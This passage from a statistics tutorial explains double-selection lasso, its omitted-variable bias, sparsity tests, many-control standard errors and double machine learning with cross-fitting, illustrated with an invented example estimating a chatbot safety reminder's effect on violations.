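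With 100,000 conversations, OLS with all 100 controls would have given the same answer and been simpler. Double selection has an advantage when the log contains many more variables. If the log also held 200,000 useless variables, OLS would have no unique solution, but the lasso cut-off would rise only to about 7, and double selection would still find the 100 controls that matter.

The example also shows that the sparsity condition is a poor guide to whether double selection will work on a single dataset. With s = 100 and n = 100,000, the quantity that should approach zero is about 13. Double selection works here anyway because every confounder strongly predicts the treatment. If the treatment coefficients were also near the cut-off, double selection could miss many of the confounders.

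### The original simulations

Belloni and colleagues tested the method on simulated samples of 100 observations with 200 controls and a true effect of 0.5. The controls' coefficients fell off quickly, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so approximate sparsity was a reasonable assumption.

| Treatment variance explained by controls | Outcome variance explained by controls | Error, single | Coverage, single | Error, double | Coverage, double |
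|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.137 | 79.5% | 0.107 | 93.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.110 | 93.6% | 0.107 | 94.2% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.402 | 1.3% | 0.109 | 92.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.489 | 2.6% | 0.104 | 93.8% |

Error is the root-mean-square error. When the controls strongly predicted the treatment, single selection was almost always wrong. The rows with 0% in the second column match the well-targeted reminder example, where the controls' direct influence cancels their influence through the treatment. In the third row, omitting every control causes a bias of −0.4, which accounts for almost all of the error.

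In a separate run of 10,000 samples with moderately predictive controls, the distribution of single-selection estimates had two peaks instead of a bell shape. An interval calculated from the normal distribution can't describe such estimates.

Double selection did slightly worse when the noise varied between observations, with coverage of 90% to 92%. It did about as well as in the table when the researchers added many small random coefficients, a mild departure from sparsity. In the main simulations, adding a ridge prediction of the treatment to the candidate controls brought coverage to between 94% and 95%, but more than doubled the error when the controls only weakly predicted the treatment.

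In 26 further designs, double selection became less accurate as the sparsity assumption became less realistic, but it still beat the other usable methods. These results are strong evidence against single selection but weaker evidence about safety logs, where nobody knows whether the coefficients fall off as quickly.

### Abortion and crime

The main application used the dataset on abortion and crime in US states that Hahn and colleagues later reanalysed. The economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt had argued in 2001 that legalised abortion reduced crime about two decades later. Their regressions included eight controls, such as police numbers, income and beer consumption, and also adjusted for differences between states and years.

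In the 2012 version, Belloni and colleagues used 576 observations of yearly changes in 48 states. They expanded the eight controls to 251 by adding squares, interactions, initial conditions and trends. This allowed for the possibility that states with high initial abortion rates were already on a different path. The table shows estimated effects on the logarithm of each crime rate, with standard errors in brackets.

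| Controls | Violent crime | Property crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight | −0.152 (0.034) | −0.108 (0.022) | −0.204 (0.068) |
| All 251, by OLS | 0.294 (0.472) | −0.068 (0.157) | 0.321 (1.109) |
| Double selection | −0.087 (0.181) | −0.094 (0.051) | 0.006 (0.280) |
| Double selection plus original eight | −0.044 (0.176) | −0.093 (0.051) | −0.166 (0.216) |

With the original controls, abortion appears to reduce all three kinds of crime. With double selection, the intervals for violent crime and murder include large effects in both directions, and the estimate for property crime is no longer significant at the 5% level. Donohue and Levitt's conclusion therefore depends on leaving out initial conditions and the trends associated with them, though this doesn't show that they were wrong.

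Most of the selected controls came from the treatment equation. For violent crime, lasso chose ten controls that predicted the abortion rate and one that predicted crime. For property crime, it chose eight that predicted the abortion rate and six that predicted crime. For murder, it chose eight that predicted the abortion rate and none that predicted murder. The selected controls explained over 90% of the variance in abortion rates but only between 0.4% and 12% of the variance in crime. Choosing controls only by how well they predicted murder would have left the regression with no controls except the year effects.

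The application has not held up as well as the argument for a second selection step. Kolesár and colleagues repeated the published analysis, which had a somewhat larger set of controls, and found a coding error in the step that removed redundant ones. Correcting the error changed little, but the estimates depended on which redundant controls were removed. About three trillion choices were possible, all equivalent for OLS. Across a random selection of them, the estimate for violent crime ranged from −0.216 to −0.109, and the estimates for the three crimes moved by between 1.2 and 1.9 standard errors. Centring variables at a different point before squaring them could reverse the sign of the estimates for violent crime and murder.

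They also developed two tests of sparsity. One checks whether lasso fits the data much worse than OLS, and the other checks whether the two approaches give treatment effects that differ by more than chance would explain. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes examined, which came from this study and two others. When an analyst reports double selection next to OLS as a robustness check, a disagreement may therefore mean that the sparsity assumption is false, not that OLS is unreliable.

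Kolesár and colleagues recommend OLS with all the controls, and standard errors designed for many controls, unless the number of controls, p, is close to or larger than the number of observations, n. In the simplest case, assuming sparsity can reduce the standard error to no less than √(1 − p/n) times its OLS value. With a fifth as many controls as observations, the reduction is at most 11%. For a developer with 1,000 logged variables and 100,000 conversations, it is at most half a percent, which hardly justifies the extra assumption. Double selection is more useful when the log is small, or when interactions and text features push the number of controls towards the number of conversations.

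## When double selection still leaves bias

Double selection removes confounding only if at least one of its two lassos selects each control that matters. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, showed that both can miss the same controls, even in a large sample with few confounders. In one of their simulations, with 10,000 observations and 4,000 controls, both lassos nearly always missed all five of the controls that affected the treatment and the outcome.

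### Controls that both lassos miss

Each of the five controls had a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with 1 for the noise. With a coefficient of 1 in both equations, a typical change in one of these controls therefore moved the treatment or the outcome a twentieth as much as the noise did. A penalty strict enough to exclude thousands of useless controls also excludes controls with effects this small.

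Wüthrich and Zhu derived a threshold for a standard penalty, assuming normal noise and relevant controls that are uncorrelated with one another. If the useless controls are also nearly uncorrelated with the relevant ones, lasso almost always selects nothing when every relevant control satisfies

|coefficient| × standard deviation of the control ≤ σ √(3 log p / n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 10,000 observations and 4,000 controls, the right-hand side is about 0.05σ. If the condition holds in both equations, both lassos miss everything in about 97% of samples or more. If the product is more than about three times the threshold in either equation, double selection almost always finds the control.

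Leaving out the five controls biases the estimate by about 1.2 standard errors, based on the omitted-variable formula, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true effect about 77% of the time.

Bias can grow as the controls get stronger if the lassos still miss them. In a smaller simulation, with 500 observations, 200 controls and the same coefficients, Wüthrich and Zhu varied the standard deviation of the five relevant controls. At 0.05, the lassos missed all five, but the bias was only about 0.3 standard errors because the controls hardly mattered. At 0.15, the lassos still missed all five, and the bias was about 2.3 standard errors. At 0.3, they selected some of the controls in some samples, so the estimates were biased and more variable. At 0.5, they selected all five and the bias disappeared.

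A real treatment effect can make the problem worse. As the reminder example showed, an effective safety measure can cause the outcome lasso to miss the confounders. If the treatment lasso misses them too, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero by the share of the remaining treatment variation that they explain. If that share is 10%, a true effect of −4 points would be estimated as −3.6.

### Rare categories and sparse interactions

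Rescaling the controls doesn't reduce the remaining bias. Dividing a control by its standard deviation multiplies its coefficient by the same number, so the product of the control and its coefficient stays the same. The penalty loadings in double selection already adjust for scale.

This matters for logs because many logged variables are categories, such as language, client version or topic. An indicator for a category that covers a share q of conversations has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is small for rare categories. The table shows how large a category's influence must be to reach the lasso cut-off, using the noise levels of the reminder example, 10,000 conversations and 1,000 controls.

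| Share of conversations in the category | Change in reminder probability needed | Change in violation probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10% | 8 points | 5 points |
| 1% | 24 points | 16 points |
| 0.1% | 74 points | 50 points |

An interaction between two controls can easily be as rare as the control in the table's bottom row. If 2% of conversations are in Finnish and 5% are about medicines, and the two are unrelated, only ten of the 10,000 conversations are about medicines in Finnish. Wüthrich and Zhu warn of the same problem in subgroup analyses, where a control may vary little within the subgroup, and in data where controls change little over time.

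One rare category can't bias an average effect by much, but many together can. Suppose the chatbot has 100 client versions, each used in 1% of conversations. The 30 oldest lack a filter, and without it the probability of a violation is 10 percentage points higher and the probability of a reminder 15 points higher. In 10,000 conversations, each old version has a t-value of about 2 in the outcome equation and 3 in the treatment equation. The cut-off with 1,000 controls is 5.9, so double selection selects X, the risk variable, but none of the versions.

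The estimated effect is then −2.0 points on average instead of −4, with an interval from about −3.5 to −0.6. The log contains the necessary information, but the coding spreads it across 30 variables. A single indicator for "old version" would have t-values of about 12 and 18, so both lassos would select it.

### Retirement savings and test scores

Wüthrich and Zhu also used two real datasets. With the first, which covers 9,915 US households, they estimated how eligibility for a 401(k), a retirement savings plan offered by employers, affects total wealth. They tried two sets of controls and three penalties. The estimates are in dollars, and their standard errors are about 2,000 in every row except the last, which has a standard error of about 2,400.

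| Method | 167 controls | 272 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Double selection, recommended penalty | 6,624 | 4,647 |
| Double selection, penalty halved | 6,432 | 5,648 |
| Double selection, penalty raised by half | 7,475 | 4,472 |
| OLS with all controls | 6,752 | 5,988 |
| No controls | 35,670 | 35,670 |

In the full sample, every version removes most of the apparent effect. Wüthrich and Zhu then drew 2,000 random samples of 400, 800 and 1,600 households and compared the average estimate with the full-sample estimate for the same penalty. The biases were often large and depended heavily on the penalty. The ratio of the bias to the standard deviation of the estimates didn't always shrink as the samples grew, because the standard deviation sometimes fell faster than the bias.

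The second dataset has 30,002 children and 78 controls, and is used to estimate the gap in test scores between Black and white children at age seven. In the full sample, the estimated gap was 0.68 standard deviations with all three penalties, compared with 0.85 without controls. But in samples of 1,600 children, about 20 per control, raising the penalty by 50% produced a bias about as large as the standard deviation of the estimates, while halving the penalty left almost no bias.

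Both exercises use the full-sample estimate as the benchmark because nobody knows the true value. They therefore measure how far double selection's estimates in smaller samples are from that benchmark, not their total error.

### Estimates that depend on how the controls are coded

Kolesár and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the client versions. If age affects the outcome only through whether someone is young or old, and the cutoff is somewhere in the middle of the age range, a single indicator for "old" has one non-zero coefficient, while separate indicators for each age have many, whichever age is the reference category.

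Kolesár and colleagues reanalyzed three applications, including the abortion data described earlier. The second was a study of whether deaths among semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. It had 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls, which it selected using t-tests in both equations instead of lassos. The replicated estimate was 0.548, with a standard error of 0.167. When Kolesár and colleagues changed which redundant columns they dropped, including the reference state and year, the estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657, a spread of about 2.5 standard errors. OLS with all the controls gave 0.118.

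The third application was about the effect of voters' moral values on support for Donald Trump. Changing the reference categories moved the estimates by a third to a half of a standard error, and replacing single categories with random groups of categories moved them by at least 0.9 standard errors. These are the largest differences across many codings, so two typical codings would differ by less. They are still comparable to the standard errors, which don't include this source of uncertainty.

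Kolesár and colleagues argue that how the controls are coded matters more than which penalty is used. Many penalties work in large samples if the sparsity assumption holds, but the coding determines whether it holds, so more data may not solve the problem.

### Testing for sparsity

The two sparsity tests mentioned earlier work only when there are fewer controls than observations, because both compare against OLS with all the controls. In the residual test, if sparsity holds, the sum of squared errors with only the lasso-selected controls should exceed the OLS sum only by about as much as fitting noise lowers the OLS sum. The analyst can apply this test to the outcome equation or the treatment equation.

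The other is a Hausman test, which compares the two estimated treatment effects. If the noise has constant variance, the standard error of their difference is

√(SE² of OLS − SE² of double selection).

In the client-version example, the standard errors are about 0.78 points for OLS with all 1,000 controls and 0.74 for double selection, so the difference between the estimates has a standard error of roughly 0.25. The estimates differ by 2 points, eight times that standard error. Both come from the same conversations, so they should be much closer together, and the overlap of their confidence intervals doesn't show that they agree.

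| Outcome | Hausman test | Residual test, outcome | Residual test, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Property crime | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Murder | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| Semi-skilled Black workers | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.35 |
| Trump vote minus earlier Republican vote | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| Trump vote, 2016 election | 0.95 | <0.001 | 0.001 |
| Trump vote, primaries | 0.16 | 0.10 | <0.001 |

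These are p-values for the original codings, and low values are evidence against sparsity. For five of the seven outcomes, Kolesár and colleagues found no coding that passed all three tests. But the Hausman test rejected sparsity only once at the 5% level. In the crime data, OLS was so imprecise that even a large difference between its estimate and the sparsity-based one was weak evidence against sparsity. Most of the other rejections came from the treatment equation, and controls missing from that equation bias the estimate only if they also affect the outcome. The tests therefore cast more doubt on the sparsity assumption than on any particular estimate.

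Kolesár and colleagues also warn against using the tests to decide which estimator to report. That would be another selection step based on the data, and the usual intervals don't account for it.

### The case for double selection

Wüthrich and Zhu say their findings do not contradict the theorem behind double selection, which requires s log p / √n to go to zero. With five relevant controls (s), 4,000 controls in total (p) and 10,000 observations (n), that quantity is still 0.41. The theorem limits the bias to some constant times s log p / n but doesn't give the constant, so an analyst can't use it to tell whether a particular sample is large enough.

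They also regard double selection as a clear improvement on single selection. Hué, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation in high-dimensional linear regression*, compared the two methods in simulations with 400 observations, 210 controls and a true effect of zero. Ten controls were relevant, with expected t-values of 2.5 in the outcome equation and 4 in the treatment equation.

| Penalty | Bias, single selection | Bias, double selection |
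|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated | 0.104 | 0.001 |
| Cross-validated, stricter version | 0.172 | 0.034 |
| Theoretical formula | 0.180 | 0.166 |
| Formula with penalty loadings | 0.083 | 0.169 |

Double selection had less bias than single selection in the first three rows. In the last row, which uses the kind of penalty that Belloni and colleagues recommend, double selection found only 5% of the relevant controls. Single selection's apparent advantage there is hard to interpret because it kept 5% of the useless controls while double selection kept none, so their penalties probably weren't equally strict.

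Double selection should work better for a targeted safety measure than it does in these simulations, because the main inputs to the targeting rule strongly predict the treatment. The risk of bias comes mostly from inputs that are weak, rare or split across many columns.

### Four checks on a double-selection estimate

The client-version example shows why one check isn't enough.

| Analysis | Average estimate, in points | 95% interval |
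|---|---|---|
| Double selection, recommended penalties | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.6 |
| Both penalties raised by half | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.6 |
| Both penalties halved | about −2.8 | −4.2 to −1.4 |
| Different reference version | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.6 |
| "Old version" indicator forced in | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.6 |
| OLS with all 1,000 controls | −4.0 | −5.5 to −2.5 |

**Changing both penalties can reveal missed controls.** Wüthrich and Zhu recommend raising them by 50%. If the estimate moves, the lassos are probably dropping controls that matter and were only just above the cut-off. If it doesn't move, the lassos may already have missed all the controls that matter, as with the client versions. Halving the penalties can reveal this, because about half of the old client versions then enter the regression. The 401(k) estimate with 272 controls was also more sensitive to halving the penalty, which moved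 it 1,002 dollars toward OLS, than to raising it, which moved it only 174 dollars.

Lowering the penalty doesn't always help. Wüthrich and Zhu found that halving the recommended penalty, or choosing it by cross-validation, worked well when the true effect was zero but could cause bias when the effect was nonzero. Chernozhukov and colleagues advise against using a cross-validated lasso penalty to select controls and then refitting by OLS, because that penalty was tuned for lasso without the refit. In simulations by Hué and colleagues, the cross-validated penalty performed well with uncorrelated controls but left substantial bias when neighbouring controls had strong negative correlations.

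Sometimes the conclusion depends on the penalty. Hué and colleagues reanalysed data on 90 countries and 60 controls to test whether poorer countries grow faster. With the formula penalty, double selection gave a 90% interval from −0.076 to −0.024, which supports the hypothesis. With the cross-validated penalty, the interval was −0.066 to 0.003, which includes zero. An analyst who sees this should report both results and not treat either as settled.

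The analyst can **recode the controls** by changing the reference categories, centring variables differently before squaring or multiplying them, or merging categories that might behave alike. If the estimate moves by a large fraction of its standard error, the result depends on a coding for which sparsity may not hold. A stable estimate is weaker evidence, because it can still be biased. Changing the reference version leaves the estimate at −2.0, since lasso drops the versions under either coding. Merging the old versions corrects it.

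**Controls known to drive assignment can be forced in.** This is the optional part of step 3, and Wüthrich and Zhu recommend always doing it. If adding these controls changes the estimate but leaves its standard error about the same, the lassos probably missed a confounder. If the standard error rises sharply, overlap is probably weak.

**OLS with all the controls** is a useful check on double selection whenever there are fewer controls than observations. If the gap between the two estimates is large relative to the Hausman standard error, the lassos may have missed confounders, and OLS is then the safer estimate. If OLS is very imprecise, even a large gap is weak evidence that they did. Agreement between the estimates doesn't rule out confounders missing from the log, because both methods omit them.

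### Standard errors for OLS with many controls

OLS with many controls fits part of the noise, which makes its residuals too small. The usual robust standard errors are computed from those residuals, so they are also too small. Cattaneo, Jansson and Newey (2015), in *Inference in Linear Regression Models with Many Covariates and Heteroskedasticity*, derived a correction that estimates the noise in each observation from a weighted combination of all the squared residuals.

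Cattaneo and colleagues tested their new formula on 700 observations with uneven noise, using controls that each applied to about five observations. With 281 controls, nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect 79% of the time with the usual robust formula and 95% of the time with the new one. HC3, a widely available alternative, covered it 99% of the time, but its intervals were 29% longer than the new ones. Cattaneo and colleagues also show that HC3 is conservative in large samples, so it is a reasonable fallback if the software lacks their formula.

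The correction requires every observation's leverage to be below one half. Leverage is the weight of an observation's own outcome in its fitted value, and the analyst can calculate it before looking at any results. Average leverage is roughly p/n, so there must be fewer than half as many controls as observations. A conversation in a category with m members has a leverage of at least 1/m, so a category with only one or two conversations also violates the condition. Merging such categories usually solves this.

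Logs with several conversations per user need a further adjustment. *Cluster-Robust Standard Errors for Linear Regression Models with Many Controls* (2018) provides one for groups of related observations. *Heteroskedasticity-robust inference in linear regression models with many covariates* (Jochmans, 2018) offers another estimator for regressions with very many nuisance coefficients, such as one for every account.

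These corrections also matter for double selection with a low penalty, because the usual standard errors assume that the selected controls are few relative to the sample. In the simulations by Hué and colleagues, the cross-validated penalty kept over 50 controls for 400 observations, enough to make that assumption doubtful.

Using OLS widens the interval. By the √(1 − p/n) formula given earlier, the interval for 10,000 conversations is about 5% wider with 1,000 controls and 29% wider with 4,000. In the economic growth data, which had two thirds as many controls as countries, the OLS standard error was about twice that of double selection with the formula penalty.

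In the survey by Kolesár and colleagues, only one of the 50 papers had more controls than observations, and most would have lost little precision by using OLS. An analyst who can't use OLS needs a reason to believe that sparsity holds for the controls as coded. Kolesár and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is to set a plausible limit on the size of the control coefficients. The other, for a moderate number of underlying variables, is to use double machine learning and assume that the outcome and the treatment probability change smoothly with those variables.

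## Partialling out with cross-fitting, step by step

Double selection uses lasso only to choose controls, whereas partialling out uses the predictions themselves. The analyst predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the controls, subtracts the predictions, and regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the treatment. The analyst can use any prediction method, so this approach also suits logs in which risk depends on the controls in complicated, non-linear ways.

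### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

If the analyst makes both predictions by OLS, partialling out gives the same estimate as an ordinary regression. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the slope from regressing the Y residuals on the D residuals equals the coefficient on D from regressing Y on D and all the controls.

The invented example shows why. Among risky conversations, 80% have the reminder and 11.8% end in a violation. Among the others, the figures are 20% and 4.2%. These are the predictions from X alone, and subtracting them leaves:

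| | Treatment minus prediction | Violation rate minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, reminder | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 11% − 11.8% = −0.8 points |
| Risky, no reminder | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 15% − 11.8% = +3.2 points |
| Not risky, reminder | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1% − 4.2% = −3.2 points |
| Not risky, no reminder | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 5% − 4.2% = +0.8 points |

In every row the second number is −4 times the first, so the slope is −4 points. The treatment residual is the part of the assignment that X can't predict. In this example that part is random, so comparing outcomes across its values works like an experiment.

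### Two scores for Robinson's model

The economist Peter Robinson extended this idea in 1988 to controls with an unknown, possibly curved influence. His partially linear model is the general model from double selection, without the assumption of sparsity:

Y = θD + g(X) + ζ, D = e(X) + V,

where X now stands for all the controls and e(X) is the propensity score. Write ℓ(X) for the average outcome given the controls, which equals θe(X) + g(X). Subtracting it from Y gives

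Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − e(X)) + ζ,

which is the regression of residuals on residuals.

A score is an expression whose average is zero when θ has its true value, so an analyst can estimate θ by finding the value that makes the sample average zero. Ahrens and colleagues compare two scores for this model:

naive: (Y − g(X) − θD) D,

partialling out: [(Y − ℓ(X)) − θ(D − e(X))] (D − e(X)).

Both identify θ if the analyst knows the nuisance functions. They differ in what happens when the estimates of those functions are slightly wrong. Suppose the estimate of g is off by λΔg(X), where Δg gives the shape of the error and λ its size. The average of the naive score at the true θ is then

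−λ E[Δg(X) D].

Its derivative with respect to λ is −E[Δg(X) D], which is generally nonzero if the controls predict the treatment. A small error in g therefore causes a proportional error in the estimated effect.

Now suppose the estimates of ℓ and e are off by λΔℓ(X) and λΔe(X). The partialling-out score becomes

[ζ − λ(Δℓ − θΔe)] (V − λΔe).

Multiplying out gives four terms. The average of ζV is zero because ζ is unrelated to the treatment. The two terms in λ each multiply a function of X by noise that X doesn't predict, so they average zero as well. What remains is

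λ² E[(Δℓ − θΔe) Δe].

The derivative at λ = 0 is zero, whatever shape the errors have. A score with this property is called Neyman orthogonal, after Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959 for testing hypotheses.

### The product of two errors

The expression Δℓ − θΔe is the error in g, so the remaining bias is the error in the outcome equation multiplied by the error in the treatment equation. In the invented example, the true slopes on X are 0.038 for the outcome and 0.3 for the treatment. If a penalty shrinks both by 20%, the residuals still contain 0.0076 X and 0.06 X, and the estimate is

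(−0.04 × 0.16 + 0.0076 × 0.06) / (0.16 + 0.06²) = −0.0363.

The bias is 0.0037, or 0.37 points. In the earlier ridge example, shrinking the coefficient on X by 20% in a single outcome regression causes a bias of 0.012, or 1.2 points.

| Shrinkage | Bias, outcome regression only | Bias, partialling out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 0.37 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 0.09 points |
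| 5% | 0.3 points | 0.02 points |

Halving the shrinkage halves the first bias and quarters the second. This protection is limited because orthogonality concerns small errors. If both predictions are poor, as in the top row, the product of their errors is still large.

If the treatment predictions are exactly right, errors in the outcome predictions cause no bias. If the outcome predictions are exactly right instead, errors in the treatment predictions cause only a little bias. For example, shrinking the treatment slope by 20% gives an estimate of −3.9, because the leftover 0.06 X acts like measurement error in the treatment and pulls the estimate towards zero. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) also analyses a version that subtracts an estimate of g instead of ℓ. This version is unbiased if either the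 treatment predictions or the estimate of g is right, but g is harder to estimate than ℓ because the analyst has to separate it from the treatment effect first.

### Overfitting bias and cross-fitting

Orthogonality deals with regularisation bias, but flexible models can also overfit, which means they fit some of the noise in their training data. If the analyst then computes residuals on the same data, those residuals lack some of the noise they should contain.

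Suppose the outcome model memorises 20% of each conversation's deviation from the correct prediction, and the treatment model memorises 50%. The outcome residuals shrink to 80% of their proper size and the treatment residuals to 50%. The estimated slope is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times the true effect, or −6.4 points. Swapping the percentages gives −2.5 points. OLS also memorises noise, but it does so identically in both regressions. The distortions therefore cancel, and partialling out with OLS, as in the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, needs no special precautions.

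Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an example in which memorisation biases the estimated treatment effect even though the predictions are excellent. The share of memorised noise falls almost as fast as 1/√n, which is better than most machine learning methods achieve, but the bias still grows relative to the standard error as the sample gets larger.

Cross-fitting removes this bias by never predicting a conversation with a model that was trained on it. The analyst splits the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this until every conversation has a prediction, so the final estimate still uses the whole log. The errors in those predictions are then independent of the conversation's own noise, so the products of the errors and the noise average out.

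Ahrens and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with a true treatment effect of zero. They estimated the effect using 200 instruments, which are variables that change the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. Only six of the instruments mattered. Every method used an orthogonal score, so differences in bias came from overfitting. With boosted trees and no cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37 and none of the 95% intervals contained zero. With five-fold cross-fitting, the bias was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

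### The algorithm

The combination of an orthogonal score and cross-fitting is double machine learning, or DML. For the reminder, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Assign users at random to K folds, keeping all of a user's conversations in the same fold.
2. For each fold, train one model that predicts Y from the controls and another that predicts D, using only the other folds. Any tuning, such as the choice of a penalty, also has to stay within those folds.
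3. Predict Y and D for the conversations in the fold left out, and subtract the predictions to get the residuals Ỹ and D̃.
4. Pool the residuals from all the folds and compute θ̂ = Σ D̃Ỹ / Σ D̃².
5. Compute a standard error that groups conversations by user.
6. Repeat everything with new random folds, and combine the results.

The first step matters because a user's conversations resemble each other, and account age and past activity can identify a user almost uniquely. If some of a user's conversations were in the training folds, a flexible model could memorise their outcomes and predict the same outcomes for that user's held-out conversations. This would bring back the overfitting that cross-fitting is meant to prevent.

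For step 5, let ûᵢ = Ỹᵢ − θ̂D̃ᵢ be the final residual. The standard error is

√( Σ over users of (Σ D̃ᵢûᵢ over the user's conversations)² ) / Σ D̃ᵢ².

With one conversation per user, this is the usual robust formula. If instead 1,000 users have ten conversations each, and the products D̃ᵢûᵢ have a correlation of 0.1 within a user, the standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 1.38, from 0.66 to 0.91 points. Ignoring the grouping would make the reported interval more than a quarter too narrow. The formula needs no extra term for uncertainty about the predictions because, if they are accurate enough, an orthogonal score and cross-fitting make this uncertainty negligible in large samples.

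Step 6 deals with the randomness of the split. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues estimated one effect from 176 treated and 228 untreated observations. Five random splits gave estimates between 3,204 and 3,486 dollars, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend reporting the median estimate, with the standard error

√( median of [SEₛ² + (θ̂ₛ − median estimate)²] ),

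where s numbers the splits. If five splits gave −4.1, −3.8, −4.0, −4.4 and −3.9, each with a standard error of 0.70, the analyst would report −4.0 with a standard error of 0.71. A much larger spread would be a warning of unstable models or poor overlap, and taking the median wouldn't cure either.

### How accurate the predictions have to be

The product of the two errors has to shrink faster than the standard error, which falls as 1/√n. A common sufficient condition is that each prediction's typical distance from the true function falls faster than n^(−1/4). This is much weaker than requiring the 1/√n rate of a correctly specified regression with a few controls. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at the rate n^(−1/4), compared with four times at 1/√n.

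The errors have to fall faster than n^(−1/4) for the bias to shrink relative to the standard error. With 10,000 conversations and 20% shrinkage in both equations, the bias is 0.37 points and the standard error is 0.66, so a nominal 95% interval has about 91% coverage. If the errors fell exactly as n^(−1/4), a million conversations would reduce them from 20% to 6.3%, the bias to 0.037 points, and the standard error to 0.066. The ratio of bias to standard error would be the same, so coverage would still be about 91%.

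An outcome model that improves slowly adds little bias if the treatment model improves fast enough to keep the product of their errors small. With the partialling-out score, the treatment model's error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) however fast the outcome model improves, because the square of that error also enters the bias unless the effect is zero. These conditions are easier to meet when the treatment is a reminder added by simple code, because the treatment is then easier to predict than the outcome.

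The condition describes what happens as the log grows, so an analyst can't verify it in the log at hand. Held-out prediction error is as weak a guide here as it was for choosing the ridge penalty. Shrinking both slopes by 20% raises the treatment model's mean squared error by only about 2% and the outcome model's by less than 0.1%.

Lasso reaches the required n^(−1/4) rate under sparsity, and there are results for neural networks and random forests under other restrictions. Ahrens and colleagues caution that many of these results do not cover the default settings of popular software, and that some tree-based methods may converge very slowly without particular choices of depth and subsampling. No known method reaches the required rate if the nuisance functions depend on many variables in an entirely unrestricted way.

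### How many folds

With more folds, each model trains on more of the log: 50% with two folds, 80% with five and 90% with ten. The models also become more alike, because their training data overlap more. In *Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds*, Velez (2026) worked out when extra folds help.

The answer depends on how the analyst combines the folds. DML1 computes a separate effect in each fold and averages them, while DML2 pools the folds first, as in step 4 above. Each DML1 effect is typically a ratio computed from only n/K observations, and ratios from small samples can have a bias of order K/n that averaging doesn't remove. In one simulation that used an instrument, with 3,000 observations and 30 folds, DML1's nominal 95% intervals covered the truth less than 87% of the time, while DML2's coverage stayed close to 95%. By contrast, the bias term is zero for the partially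 linear model and the average treatment effect, so the choice matters little there in large samples. Pooling is still the safer default because it has no downside.

Velez shows that, with pooling, the usual intervals remain valid for any number of folds, up to one per observation, if the prediction method is stable. Stable means, roughly, that replacing one training observation hardly changes the predictions. Lasso is stable in this sense under strong sparsity, but nobody knows whether deep neural networks are.

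For a narrower class of smooth prediction methods, the leading part of the remaining bias is proportional to (1 + 1/(K − 1))^(2φ), where the prediction errors fall as n^(−φ). If φ is one third, the bias is 59% larger with two folds than with one fold per observation, 16% larger with five, 7% with ten and 3% with twenty. Velez therefore recommends ten folds over five, and there seems to be little reason to use many more than ten.

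### Logs with more than one kind of grouping

Keeping each user's conversations in the same fold isn't enough if conversations are also related in other ways. Suppose many users start from the same prompt templates, and each template has quirks that the controls miss. Two conversations are then related if they share a user or a template. With 20,000 users and 40 templates, precision depends mainly on the number of templates.

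In this case, cross-fitting requires more models and leaves less training data for each. To keep the training data independent of the held-out conversations, the analyst has to exclude every conversation that shares a user or a template with them. With five groups of users and five groups of templates, there are 25 blocks to predict, and each model trains on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the log and only 32 templates.

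*Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (Chen and Chiang, 2026) proves that an orthogonal score can give valid intervals here without splitting the data. The proof limits how complicated the prediction errors can be, instead of making them independent of the data. With high probability, the estimated functions have to lie in a shrinking neighbourhood of the true ones that is simple enough for the memorised noise to be negligible.

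They also question cross-fitting more generally, writing that little general theory shows its advantages, even for independent data. But coverage rose from zero to 96% with cross-fitting in the boosted-tree simulation, which is strong evidence against routinely dropping it. Ahrens and colleagues add that guarantees without cross-fitting exist for relatively few machine learning tools. The two positions are compatible because the risk of skipping cross-fitting depends on the model. Cross-fitting has little downside with thousands of independent users, but using the full sample is a reasonable alternative with a few dozen templates and a simple method such as lasso.

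The theory also assumes that group labels are interchangeable and that conversations with no group in common are independent. Templates may meet these assumptions, but calendar days often don't, because an unusual Monday tends to be followed by an unusual Tuesday.

### Effects that vary between conversations

Robinson's model has a single θ, but a reminder may work better in some conversations than in others. Suppose its effect is τ(X). The outcome residual is then τ(X)V plus noise, and partialling out estimates

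E[τ(X) V²] / E[V²].

For a binary treatment, the average of V² given X is e(X)(1 − e(X)). The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the effects, with the most weight where e(X), the probability of the reminder given X, is closest to 1/2.

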